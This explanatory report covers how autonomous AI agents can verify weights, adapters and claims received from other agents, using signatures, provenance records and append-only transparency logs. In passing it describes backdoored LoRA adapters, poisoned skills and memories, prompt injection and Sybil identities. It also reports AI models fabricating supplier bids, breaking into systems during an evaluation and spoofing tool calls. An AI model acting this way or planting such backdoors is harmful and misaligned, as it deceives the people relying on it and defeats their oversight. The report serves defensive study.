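# Provenance and verification between autonomous AI agents: what ledgers, records and proofs can certify about shared weights and learned claims

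## What does an agent need to know before it uses another agent's weights or claims?

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and interacting with other systems without a person approving each step. Agents have begun to reuse one another's work. One agent trains a small model or finds a better way to do a job, and another agent, often run by a different company or person, uses the result. The result's provenance is where it came from and what has happened to it since. Verification means checking the maker's claims about it.

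People face a similar problem with doctors and newspapers, whose testimony they depend on because nobody can master every subject. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes this dependence and then asks what would justify such trust in AI agents. The problem is harder between agents with different owners. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that an agent may act for people, organisations or other agents whose objectives the receiver does not know.

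### What agents pass to one another

The largest item is a whole model, which consists of an architecture and *weights*, the learned numbers that fill the architecture in. A file of weights may be many gigabytes, and nobody can find out what the model does by reading the file.

An *adapter* is a much smaller set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a fixed base model. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product UV of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while U and V at rank 16 together hold 131,072. An agent can therefore send an adapter when it would hesitate to send a full model because of its size.

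Agents also exchange *skills*, which are folders containing a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days in spring 2026. Of the June listings, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, yet 85.06% of those with readable text contained signs of privileged actions, such as running shell commands or reading credentials.

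In *Skill-to-LoRA*, Zhang and Qi (2026) turned each of 21 skill files into a LoRA adapter of about 6.03 million weights, or 24 MB, for a 27-billion-parameter model. The model solved 65 of 210 software tasks with the adapters, 59 with no skill, and 54 with the skill text in its prompt. However, an agent that receives an adapter gets six million numbers instead of a page of instructions that a person could inspect.

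Memory entries are the notes an agent keeps for later sessions and sometimes shares. Agents compile them from web pages, emails and tool output. This is a weakness because, as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes, agents later treat the outside content they saved as trusted knowledge.

*Learned claims* are statements that one agent passes to another as things it has found out, such as a measured improvement or a fact about a tool. *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a run at NVIDIA in which 13 agent workers shared 1,703 contributions in nearly 12 days, with no assigned tasks and no central planner. They were looking for a way to set the weights of a small language model using other trained models but no training data. Each contribution recorded a result, an idea or a check on someone else's work, with links to what it built on. The best method had 145 saved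 versions in its ancestry, from 15 accounts. One research team launched all the workers, so they had no obvious reason to deceive one another. Agents can't assume the same in a project such as autoresearch@home, which its makers describe on Product Hunt as open to any agent on the internet.

### Agent A's offer to agent B

Suppose agent A offers agent B, which a different owner runs, an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model that B already uses. A claims that the adapter raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 62% on extracting totals and dates from invoices. If the base model has 32 layers with matrices of the size given above, and the adapter changes two matrices per layer at rank 16, B receives about 8.4 million numbers along with A's claim.

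A bad choice of weights or claims could do ordinary damage. In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026) imagines a finance team that installs an add-on to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier calls because the automation has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can show which add-on ran, and the marketplace cannot confirm who published it or whether it changed after installation.

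Even read charitably, A's sentence leaves out most of what B needs. B would want to know how many documents A used, how A scored them, and whether A tried forty adapters and reported only the best result. On a test set of 500 invoices, a gain of two points is ten invoices. Zhang and Qi's gain over the model with no skill was 2.9 points, or six tasks, and a different sample of 210 similar tasks would typically move a pass rate like theirs by about three points.

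One remedy is to give claims more structure. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), a system of cooperating research agents, a shared finding includes the observed result, the proposed interpretation, the tested conditions, the remaining uncertainty and references to the supporting records. A might report that 310 of 500 invoices were correct with the adapter and 300 without it, that the adapter seems to help with tables, that all the invoices were in English, and that handwriting is untested, and then attach the logs. B can now judge whether the claim applies to its own documents. It still has only A's word for the first four entries, though it can check the logs.

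### Why A's word is not enough

A may be lying. In a simulated vending-machine business run by Andon Labs, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 earned a record average balance while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). People already plant harmful skills in real registries, though how often is hard to say. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected 98,380 skills, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that 157 of them, or about 0.16%, were confirmed malicious. Because that count includes only confirmed cases, it is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total. *SKILLLITE* also cites Cisco's statement that a single campaign planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, "roughly 20% of the registry". That share implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, far below the March total, so it presumably describes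 an earlier date.

A may be honest but mistaken. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for unintended flaws in 48,682 ClawHub skills (counted in March, by a different method from Xiong and Zhang's). Manual review confirmed 315 skills in which input from the agent could run as code. In a sandbox, they exploited 21 of the 22 of these flaws they tried, but with a live agent, injected text reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of the flagged skills they sampled. Claims can also mislead by accident. In the Agora run, a worker posted an untested hypothesis with a placeholder score of −1, and because lower scores were better, the leader board ranked it first.

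Someone may have compromised A, possibly without breaking in. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* concerns content that enters through normal operation, and the attacker in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) needs only to write into a shared store that the agent reads. An agent with a poisoned memory passes on false information in good faith. An attacker can also break in. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was open to anyone, so an outsider could have impersonated any agent there and edited any post.

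Finally, A may be one of many identities that a single party controls, which security researchers call *Sybil identities*. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz counted only about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. If B asks ten other agents about the adapter and all ten recommend it, B has still heard only one opinion if A's owner runs them all. Checking for a long record of good conduct is not complete protection either. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) lists among the threats to shared memory an agent that behaves well for a long time and then injects false entries once others trust it.

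### Six separate questions

B's question, "can I use this?", breaks up into six.

| Property | What B wants to know about A's adapter |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who made it? |
| Integrity | Is B's copy identical to the file the maker released? |
| Lineage | Which base model, data and earlier adapters does it derive from? |
| Process | Did A train it in the way A states? |
| Quality | Does it bring the stated gain, and on documents like B's? |
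| Harmlessness | Does it do anything else, such as altering a bank account number when a certain phrase appears? |

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. People who build and sell verification tools sometimes blur this distinction, and B can lose money whenever it has evidence for one and wrongly assumes the next.

Integrity is the easiest to establish. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. If A publishes the adapter's hash and someone alters one of the 8.4 million numbers in transit, B computes a different hash and rejects the file. B must then load the same bytes that it checked. If it checks a file on disk and then has its software open the file from that location, an attacker can swap the file in between. The system in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) prevents this by building the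 model directly from the checked bytes in memory.

A matching hash covers the file and nothing that the file points to. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a harmless-looking test skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. It passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by the firm's own count, reached 26,000 agents, according to Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The firm then changed what stood behind the link, as Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, recounts. The skill file itself had no need to change, so its hash would have matched throughout. (AIR sells security products, and the figure of 26,000 deserves some caution for that reason.)

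A hash also doesn't show where an adapter came from, because an impostor can replace both the adapter and its published hash. A *signature* is data showing that the holder of a particular key approved a particular hash. A signs the adapter's hash with a secret key, and B checks the signature with the matching public key. B then knows which key approved the file, but not who has the key today or what made the adapter. In the Agora run, for example, the server authenticated accounts, but each of the eight accounts whose logs survive had run three different models from two companies. A signature also doesn't show how the adapter will behave. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) compares trusting a signed skill to assuming that a signed program contains no malware because the operating system's vendor signed it.

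Besides knowing that A released the file, B needs to know what A built it from, because a flaw in a base model or an earlier adapter can carry over into anything derived from it. A can state this lineage in a signed provenance record, but A can also sign a record that is false or incomplete. Honest workers leave gaps too. Judging by their descriptions, four early milestones in the Agora run were predecessors of the best method, but its recorded ancestry does not include them.

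Questions about process involve a *prover*, which makes a claim about a computation, and a *verifier*, which checks it. If A says that it trained the adapter on 20,000 invoices and B asks for evidence, A is the prover and B is the verifier. A can first make a *commitment*, a short value that binds it to data it can reveal or prove something about later. For example, before training, A joins its training set to a long random number and sends B the hash of the result. B will notice if A later presents a different set, and the random number stops B from working out the data by guessing. The commitment fixes which data A is talking about but doesn't prove that A trained on it.

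Even if A did exactly what it says, the adapter may still be no good. Zhang and Qi used one training recipe for all 21 of their skills. With the matching adapter, the model went from solving one task in ten to four in ten on a test-writing skill, but from seven in ten to three in ten on a Python monitoring skill. Perfect records of the two training runs would have looked much the same.

B can measure quality without knowing anything about A. It runs the model with and without the adapter on its own invoices, for which it has the right answers, and compares how many each version gets right. Some tasks are much easier to check this way than others. Tomašev and colleagues put mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the easy end, where a delegator can check the result without trusting anyone, and open-ended research at the other, where it needs either a highly trusted partner or expensive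 oversight. Invoice extraction is fairly easy to check if B has enough labelled documents. If B has none, it must rely on an evaluator, someone whose judgement of quality others accept, and it needs a reason to trust that evaluator.

A good score doesn't show that an adapter is harmless. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger, and an adapter with a backdoor can still extract invoices as well as A promised. The attacker in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) controls the training data and procedure, writes the description that users see, and can run any test on the adapter before publishing it. Such an attacker can make sure in advance that the adapter passes whatever standard test B plans to use.

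Automatic scanning is a weak substitute, even for skills, which a scanner can at least read. The three scanners on ClawHub disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. When Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human judgements on a small pool of cases, the best scanner caught about 61% of the skills that people thought worth flagging, and the worst caught about 22%.

B can check "62% on these invoices" by working through a list of documents, but "does nothing else" is harder to check because it covers every input that B will ever give the model, including phrases that only the attacker knows. For skills, Metere proposes that the software running the agent treat an unverified skill as untrusted code and ask a person before each irreversible action. B could adopt the same rule for A's adapter, but this would put a person back into work that B's owner wanted to automate.

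## What do signatures and provenance records establish?

Before loading the invoice adapter, B can use a signature to check that the files came from A and haven't changed since A signed them, if B has the right key. A provenance record describes how A made the adapter: the base model, the data, the training steps, and the machine or service that ran them. Software companies already use both for ordinary programs, and most of the tools for models are adapted from theirs.

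### Signing a model step by step

A model or adapter usually arrives as a folder of files. A's might contain the 8.4 million numbers, a configuration file and a page of description. Signing only the weights isn't enough, because B's software also uses the configuration. With LoRA, for instance, the software normally multiplies the product UV by a scaling factor it computes from the configuration file. An attacker who raised that factor tenfold would make the adapter's changes to the model ten times as large without changing the hash of the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the template file, which specifies the text that a program wraps around a model's input. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would block the attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

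The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format for signing whole folders. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, released the software in April 2025. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format. It works like this:

1. A's software computes a hash of every file in the folder.
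2. It lists each file's path and hash in a *manifest*.
3. A signs the manifest with its secret key. The manifest and signature go into a separate file, so A doesn't have to repackage the model.
4. A publishes its public key, or a certificate that links the key to A's identity.
5. B checks the signature on the manifest, hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results before loading anything. B should also reject files that the manifest omits, since someone could have added a script to the folder.

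Publishing the key requires care. If B gets the adapter, the signature and the public key from one website, someone who takes over the website can replace all three, and B's check will still succeed. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to fetch the company's certificate from the same online catalogue as the models. A user who kept a copy of the certificate from an earlier visit would notice a replacement, but a first-time user has nothing to compare it with.

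Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, is a signing service that lets A sign without keeping a secret key. A's software creates a new pair of keys, and A logs in through an existing account, such as one at GitHub. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the new public key to that account. A signs the manifest, Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, and A can then delete the secret key. To verify the adapter, B tells the software which account and login provider it expects. B has to know these independently, because if it copied them from the certificate that came with the adapter, an impostor could pass by signing with their own account. The log doesn't show which registry distributed the file, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out.

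NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One of the signed models is Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check the signatures with NVIDIA's certificate, which confirms that NVIDIA released the files. They still have to trust NVIDIA that the Llama files match Meta's.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different arrangement, a prototype on Google's model hub, Kaggle, that signs each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's account. This is convenient, but someone could swap the file between training and upload. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests signing when the training program saves the model, which would leave less time for a swap. Signing still seems uncommon elsewhere. The abstract for a conference talk on 6 October 2026, published by OpenSSF (2026), lists unsigned models among the remaining gaps in AI provenance.

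### When someone changes the file

A signature covers exact bytes, and people often change a model's bytes before they run it. B might merge A's adapter into the base model by adding UV to W and saving the sum as a new file. B might also *quantise* the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine. After either change, A's signature no longer matches. In a talk at DevConf.CZ (2026), a Red Hat engineer listed quantised and adapter-merged models among the cases where verification still fails. B can get around this by checking A's signature before merging. But if B passes the merged model to a third agent, C, C has no file that A signed and must rely on B.

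Many people run models that a third party has quantised. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could check these files by repeating the conversion and comparing the bytes. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, and found that 198 contained model files. None recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings that the publisher had used, so an outsider did not have enough information to repeat the conversion.

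The zero is partly due to the format, since GGUF has no field for this information. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing details for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. The publishers could probably have made most of these files checkable by recording a few more settings and releasing their calibration data, which Liu and Tsai could not recreate. For comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a version of Linux whose developers have worked on the problem for a decade.

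A signature on the quantised file would not prove that it is faithful to the original model, because a dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored version. Liu and Tsai therefore want whoever quantises a model to sign a list of the inputs: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration data, the settings, and extras such as the chat template. Others could then repeat the conversion and report whether they got the same file. This would expose a converter who tampered with the file, but not a model maker who prepared the original weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation. In that case, an honest repeat of the conversion would reproduce the harmful file exactly.

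### What a provenance record adds

Liu and Tsai's list of inputs is a small provenance record. A plain OMS signature covers only the files, so it includes no such record. Maruseac and colleagues left room in the format for annotations and planned to work with the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, to add details such as training data and hardware. The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) is subtitled "Building towards tamper-proof ML metadata records", but even a tamper-proof record may have been wrong when it was created.

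Many provenance records use a format from in-toto, a project for describing the steps of a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has a *subject*, which is the hash of the item, and a *predicate*, which holds the claims about it. The signature covers both. According to the package description for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the OMS software stores its list of hashes as an in-toto statement, so a maker who signs models with it already has most of the software needed to sign provenance too.

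SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, specifies what the predicate should contain when it describes how a program was built. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists these contents as the builder's identity, the build instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of everything the build depended on. Version 1.2 of SLSA, announced in November 2025, adds guidelines for managing source code (SLSA, 2025).

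Training fits this scheme if treated as a build. The subject of A's record would be the adapter's hash. The dependencies would be the base model and the 20,000 training invoices, each with a hash. The parameters would include rank 16 and the number of passes over the data.

The builder's identity matters most, because it determines whom B has to trust. If A trains the adapter on its own computer and signs the record itself, B is relying on A's account of its own work. If a hosted training service runs the job and signs the record with a key that A can't reach, A would have to deceive or corrupt the service to get a false record. B then needs a reason to trust the service, but may already have one if many other agents use that service.

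Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, apply a similar idea to agents that write code. In their design, software around the agent records each session's prompts, models and tool calls. It stores the logs where the agent can't reach them and signs a statement linking the logs to the finished code change. They report no results from using the design, but keeping logs away from the agent seems wise. They cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The reviewers found tool-call spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

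A *bill of materials* is an inventory of what an item contains. The two main standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have extensions for listing AI models, datasets and configurations. The standards body Ecma has published CycloneDX as ECMA-424. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces government support for these inventories from a 2023 statement by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to 2026 guidelines from the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies. If someone finds a flaw in a base model, B can search its inventories for every adapter that depends on that model.

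This works only if the inventories are accurate, and the maker usually writes them. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that labels each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved and attaches a pointer to the evidence. With these labels, B could at least see which entries rely on A's own statements.

The most ambitious proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer the model gives. The maker hashes every training document, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains. This structure, a *Merkle tree*, lets the maker show later that a particular document was in the set without revealing the others. The maker signs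 the final hash in a training-data record. The record for the weights contains the hash of the training-data record, and further records for quantisation, deployment and individual answers continue the chain in the same way.

The links in this chain don't prove which data A trained on. A can put the hash of any data record into its record for the weights, even if it never used that data. Proving that a document was on the signed list doesn't show that A trained on it, or that A used nothing else. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that current approaches can't efficiently bind data to the resulting model. The maker also fills in the entries in Sharif's sample record for whether all the data is licensed and how many documents a search for poisoned data flagged.

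Sharif's draft is also a long way from being a standard. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif posted the first version on 31 March 2026 and the second on 26 August. Liu and Tsai list the second as an individual submission, so the IETF hasn't endorsed it.

### Tying a key to an agent

So far A has been little more than a name attached to a key. B may also want to know which company runs A and whether that company allows A to distribute adapters.

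A certificate can link A's key to a company's name if B trusts whoever issued it. An alternative is the *decentralised identifier*, which the World Wide Web Consortium has standardised. It is a lasting name that leads to a document with the owner's current public keys, so A can replace a key and keep its name. No central authority has to approve these names, so one party can create thousands of them. A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement from an issuer about the holder of an identifier. For example, an accounting firm could issue one stating that A is its agent and may publish invoice tools until December. B would check the firm's signature, the expiry date and A's possession of the key. B would still be relying on the firm's reputation for the truth of the statement.

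None of this identifies the model doing the work. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the identity of the model, the agent built on it (with its instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority delegated by a person or company. It rates SPIFFE, a standard for identifying processes, as ready for use, but SPIFFE authenticates the container rather than its contents. A's operator could replace the model behind A's key, and the new signatures would be as valid as the old ones. The accounts in the Agora run that each used three different models are a harmless example. The operator could also copy A's weights and run a hundred instances with one key. To learn which weights are running, B would need something like hardware attestation.

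Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (passwords for online services). If ten agents shared a signing key this way, B could not tell which of them had made the adapter.

Someone who steals A's key can sign files as A until other agents learn of the theft. Sigstore lowers this risk because A keeps no long-lived key, but an attacker who takes over A's GitHub account can get a new certificate in A's name. An attacker may also get A to sign a malicious file without stealing anything, by hiding instructions in a web page that A reads and obeys.

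The remedy for a stolen key is *revocation*, a public notice that the key is no longer valid. In Sharif's draft, the provider removes the key from its published list and posts a signed notice. Sharif also tries to limit the damage with three levels of keys. The root key lasts for years and stays in secure hardware, the keys for signing models last for months, and the provider replaces the keys for signing answers at least monthly. A thief who steals an answer-signing key can forge answers from one deployment for a few weeks, but the root key would let them forge the entire chain.

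Revoking a key makes its older signatures harder to trust. Suppose someone stole A's key on 1 June. B wants to keep using what A signed in May, but the thief can sign a file in July and date it May. B therefore needs evidence of the date from someone who doesn't hold the key, such as a timestamping service or a public log. B also has to keep checking for revocation notices, because the signature on a stored adapter will still pass the mathematical check after the key is revoked.

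Old versions cause a similar problem. If A fixes a flaw in its adapter, the flawed version still has a valid signature, and an attacker can offer it to B as the latest one. Metere's proposed manifest for skills includes a version number that can only go up, and the agent's software refuses any version older than one it has already seen.

### Assertions and evidence

Once B has checked the key, the signature and the hashes, it knows that this file was signed with A's key and, if A signed a provenance record, what A claims about the training. B still doesn't know whether those claims are true or, as Kainan and Hershman add, whether they include every relevant fact. For example, A could have left 39 failed training runs out of the record.

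B can check parts of the record for itself:

| Entry in A's record | What B can check | What B still takes from A |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the adapter | Whether B's copy has the same hash | Nothing |
| Hash of the base model | Whether B uses the same base model | That training started from this model |
| Hash of the 20,000 invoices | Whether the invoices match the hash, if A discloses them | That A trained on these invoices and no others |
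| Rank 16, three passes over the data | The rank, from the shape of the matrices | The number of passes |
| Accuracy of 62% | The accuracy on B's own labelled invoices | How A arrived at its figure |

The entries in the right-hand column are assertions, but signing them has some value because A can't easily deny them later. If A signs a statement that its data contained no confidential documents, and a customer then finds its own invoices in the data, the customer can show the statement to others. This gives A a reason to be careful if it has a reputation or a contract to lose, but a newly created identity has neither.

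A record is more useful if it shows what kind of evidence supports each claim. Metere's manifest gives every skill one of four levels. *Unverified* is the default. *Declared* means a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for the limits on what it does. *Tested* means the skill has also passed a set of adversarial tests. *Formal* requires a machine-checkable proof, which Metere regards as an aspiration for now. The agent's software rejects a skill if its signer lacks the authority to award the level in the manifest, so A couldn't label its own work as tested.

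*A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), a draft that Google staff submitted to the IETF in June 2026, proposes a similar scale, with five levels, for the privacy and security claims of AI services. At level 1 the provider publishes the program, and at level 2 others can also run it. Level 3 requires the source code, level 4 source code from which anyone can rebuild the same program, and level 5 a formal proof. The provider chooses a level for each claim and links to the evidence, and an outside evaluator checks whether the evidence supports it. The scale measures how easily an outsider could catch a false claim, so a claim at level 1 may still be true.

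Better evidence about training still wouldn't tell B whether the adapter is harmless. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that enforces signed claims about training before a model is released, but acknowledges that subtle backdoors may need separate tests. A might have bought its 20,000 invoices from a supplier who had planted a few hundred examples that teach the model to change a bank account number. Every entry in A's provenance record would then be accurate, but the adapter would still redirect payments.

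## What does an append-only ledger add?

A signed provenance record doesn't show when A signed it, or whether A has also signed records that contradict it. A could sign a record for B stating that the adapter was trained on 20,000 invoices, and another for a third agent, C, stating that it was trained on 5,000. After a complaint, A could sign a more cautious record and backdate it to last month, and all three signatures would be valid.

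An *append-only ledger*, or log, is a record that people can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. Suppose B and C accept only records that appear in the same public log. A can still register two contradictory records, but anyone can now find both, and A can't insert a new record among last month's entries.

### From a chain of hashes to a tree

The simplest log of this kind is a *hash chain*, in which the operator hashes each entry together with the result for the entry before it:

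c₁ = H(e₁), c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ e₂), c₃ = H(c₂ ‖ e₃), and so on.

H is the hash function, e₁ is the first entry, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each result depends on every earlier entry. If B writes down c₁₀₀ today and the operator later alters the third entry, the chain will no longer produce the value B wrote down. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to timestamp documents.

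To check one entry in a chain, B needs every entry that came after it. For the oldest entry in a log of 1,048,576 entries of 32 bytes each, that is about 34 MB. A Merkle tree, which Sharif's draft uses for training documents, reduces this to less than a kilobyte. In the tree below, the log's entries are at the bottom, e5 is A's provenance record, and the single hash at the top is the *root*.

```
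                       root
                 /              \
          h0123*                  h4567
          /    \                 /     \
       h01      h23           h45       h67*
      /   \    /   \         /   \     /   \
     h0   h1  h2   h3      h4*   h5   h6   h7
     |    |   |    |       |     |    |    |
     e0   e1  e2   e3      e4    e5   e6   e7
```

To show that e5 is in the log, the operator sends B the three hashes marked with an asterisk. These form an *inclusion proof*. B already has A's record and computes the rest:

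1. h5 = H(0 ‖ e5)
2. h45 = H(1 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)
3. h4567 = H(1 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)
4. root = H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)

B then compares the result with the root the operator signed. If they match, e5 is in the tree, since nobody knows a practical way to find false hashes that lead to the same root. The 0 and 1 at the start distinguish entries from pairs. Without them, someone could present the joined hashes h4 and h5 as an entry.

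Three 32-byte hashes take up 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

An inclusion proof covers one version of the log, and B also needs to know that the operator hasn't rewritten older entries since. Suppose B saved the signed root, H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45), when the log had six entries, the last of them A's. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends B a *consistency proof* containing h0123, h45 and h67. B recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If both match the signed roots, the new log begins with the same six entries in the same order. If the operator had altered e2, h0123 would have changed, and no single set of hashes would produce both roots.

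These definitions come from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. The paper shows that a consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For the log of 1,048,576 entries, this is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

### What Certificate Transparency detects

Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of such logs. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate from a certification authority, which vouches that a key belongs to that site. If an authority gives someone else a certificate for the bank's site, by mistake or otherwise, that person can impersonate the bank. The bank might never find out, because only the victims receive the false certificate.

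Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs. The log operator returns a signed timestamp, and browsers can refuse any certificate that comes without one. The bank, or a service working for it, regularly downloads the new entries and looks for certificates it didn't request.

Logging doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. An impostor can use the certificate until someone notices the log entry, the authority revokes the certificate and the revocation reaches browsers, but the impostor has to leave public evidence first. A log would also help A if someone stole its key. If B accepts only adapters with a log entry, a thief who signs a file as A has to add an entry that A can see. If A checks the log once a day, the thief has up to a day before A finds out.

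An append-only ledger works only if someone checks it. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, writes that logs are "useless without monitoring". Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checking that the operator behaves correctly from checking that the entries are safe to rely on, and adds that people often do some of these checks and believe they have done them all.

Outsiders have caught problems in logs without needing the operator's cooperation. In July 2025, Andrew Ayer found data missing from a certificate log that Cloudflare wanted the Chrome browser to accept. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, announced that Cloudflare had withdrawn its request for that whole group of logs. The cause was still unknown, so the missing data may have resulted from an ordinary fault.

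Monitoring log entries is harder for adapters than for certificates. A bank knows which certificates it requested, so it can recognise a false one. Likewise, A can recognise an adapter it didn't release. But if A itself released a bad adapter, anyone else reading the log finds only a hash and A's description, so someone would have to download the file and test it.

Adding a log can take little work. Valsorda added one to a service for looking up encryption keys in fewer than 500 lines of code. He also describes the Go Checksum Database, in which Google logs the name, version and hash of every package it observes for the programming language Go. The standard download command checks an inclusion proof for each package, and package authors don't have to manage keys. A model hub could do this for adapters, but the log would only establish that everyone gets the same file under the same name.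 It wouldn't establish who made the file.

### When readers see different logs

A dishonest operator can get around all these proofs by keeping two logs, one with a forged adapter and one without, and showing the first to B and the second to A. B gets a valid inclusion proof, A finds nothing wrong, and each log is consistent with its own past. A and B would discover the deception if they compared roots, but they may never communicate. Laurie and colleagues therefore tell readers to treat a certificate log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms close this gap.

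A *witness* is an independent party that signs a log's root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed. It doesn't read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one honest witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but that ruling out two versions of the log takes several. Suppose agents A and B both require signatures from 10 of the same 15 witnesses. Any two groups of 10 share at least 5 members, so the operator could get two versions accepted only if at least 5 witnesses signed incompatible histories.

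The arithmetic depends on A and B using the same list. A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, another log system, points out that if the client and the monitor trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each group a different tree and nobody will notice. An operator can also hide a recent entry from A by serving an old root. Valsorda deals with this by checking the time on the witnesses' signatures.

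There are still few witnesses to choose from. Transparency.dev reports 15 dedicated devices held by custodians around the world, but one team at Google, TrustFabric, is responsible for them all, so B would be wrong to count them as 15 independent parties. Transparency.dev wants more organisations to run witnesses. IPng, in *Certificate Transparency*, lists a staging (pre-release) witness that it has tested with 50,000 logs, but its production witness is still under construction. Geomys, in *The Navigli Staging Witness*, offers another staging witness and says it has decent odds of running into bugs. One witness can serve thousands of logs because it never examines their contents, so capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. Agents need more organisations with reputations of their own to run witnesses.

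### SCITT, a log for any signed statement

The IETF has generalised Certificate Transparency to other kinds of statement under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe how it works. For A's adapter, the steps would be these:

1. A signs a statement, such as its provenance record, that names A and the adapter. If the record is very large or confidential, A can sign its hash instead.
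2. A sends the statement to a *transparency service*, which runs a log.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy. The policy might, for instance, admit only agents with a certificate from a known company. The service has to publish the policy in the log too.
4. The service adds the statement and returns a *receipt*, which is a signed inclusion proof.
5. A attaches the receipt, and B can check everything without contacting the service.

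The service doesn't have to understand the statement, and A may even encrypt it, so a receipt doesn't show that the service reviewed the content. Birkholz and colleagues write that "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer". A may also withhold statements. If B rejects statements without receipts, as Birkholz and colleagues advise, A can't use unregistered statements with B, but it can still leave the 39 failed training runs unregistered.

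A could sign a statement in May and register it in August, so the receipt gives only the latest date on which A could have signed.

Entries are permanent, which is awkward if A puts a customer's name in one. Valsorda's service keeps email addresses out of its log by replacing them with hashes made with a secret key. If a user leaves, the operator can't delete the entry, but it can stop providing what others would need to link it to that person. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even if a log contains only hashes, outsiders might use the timing of its entries to work out the order in which a company built and released its products.

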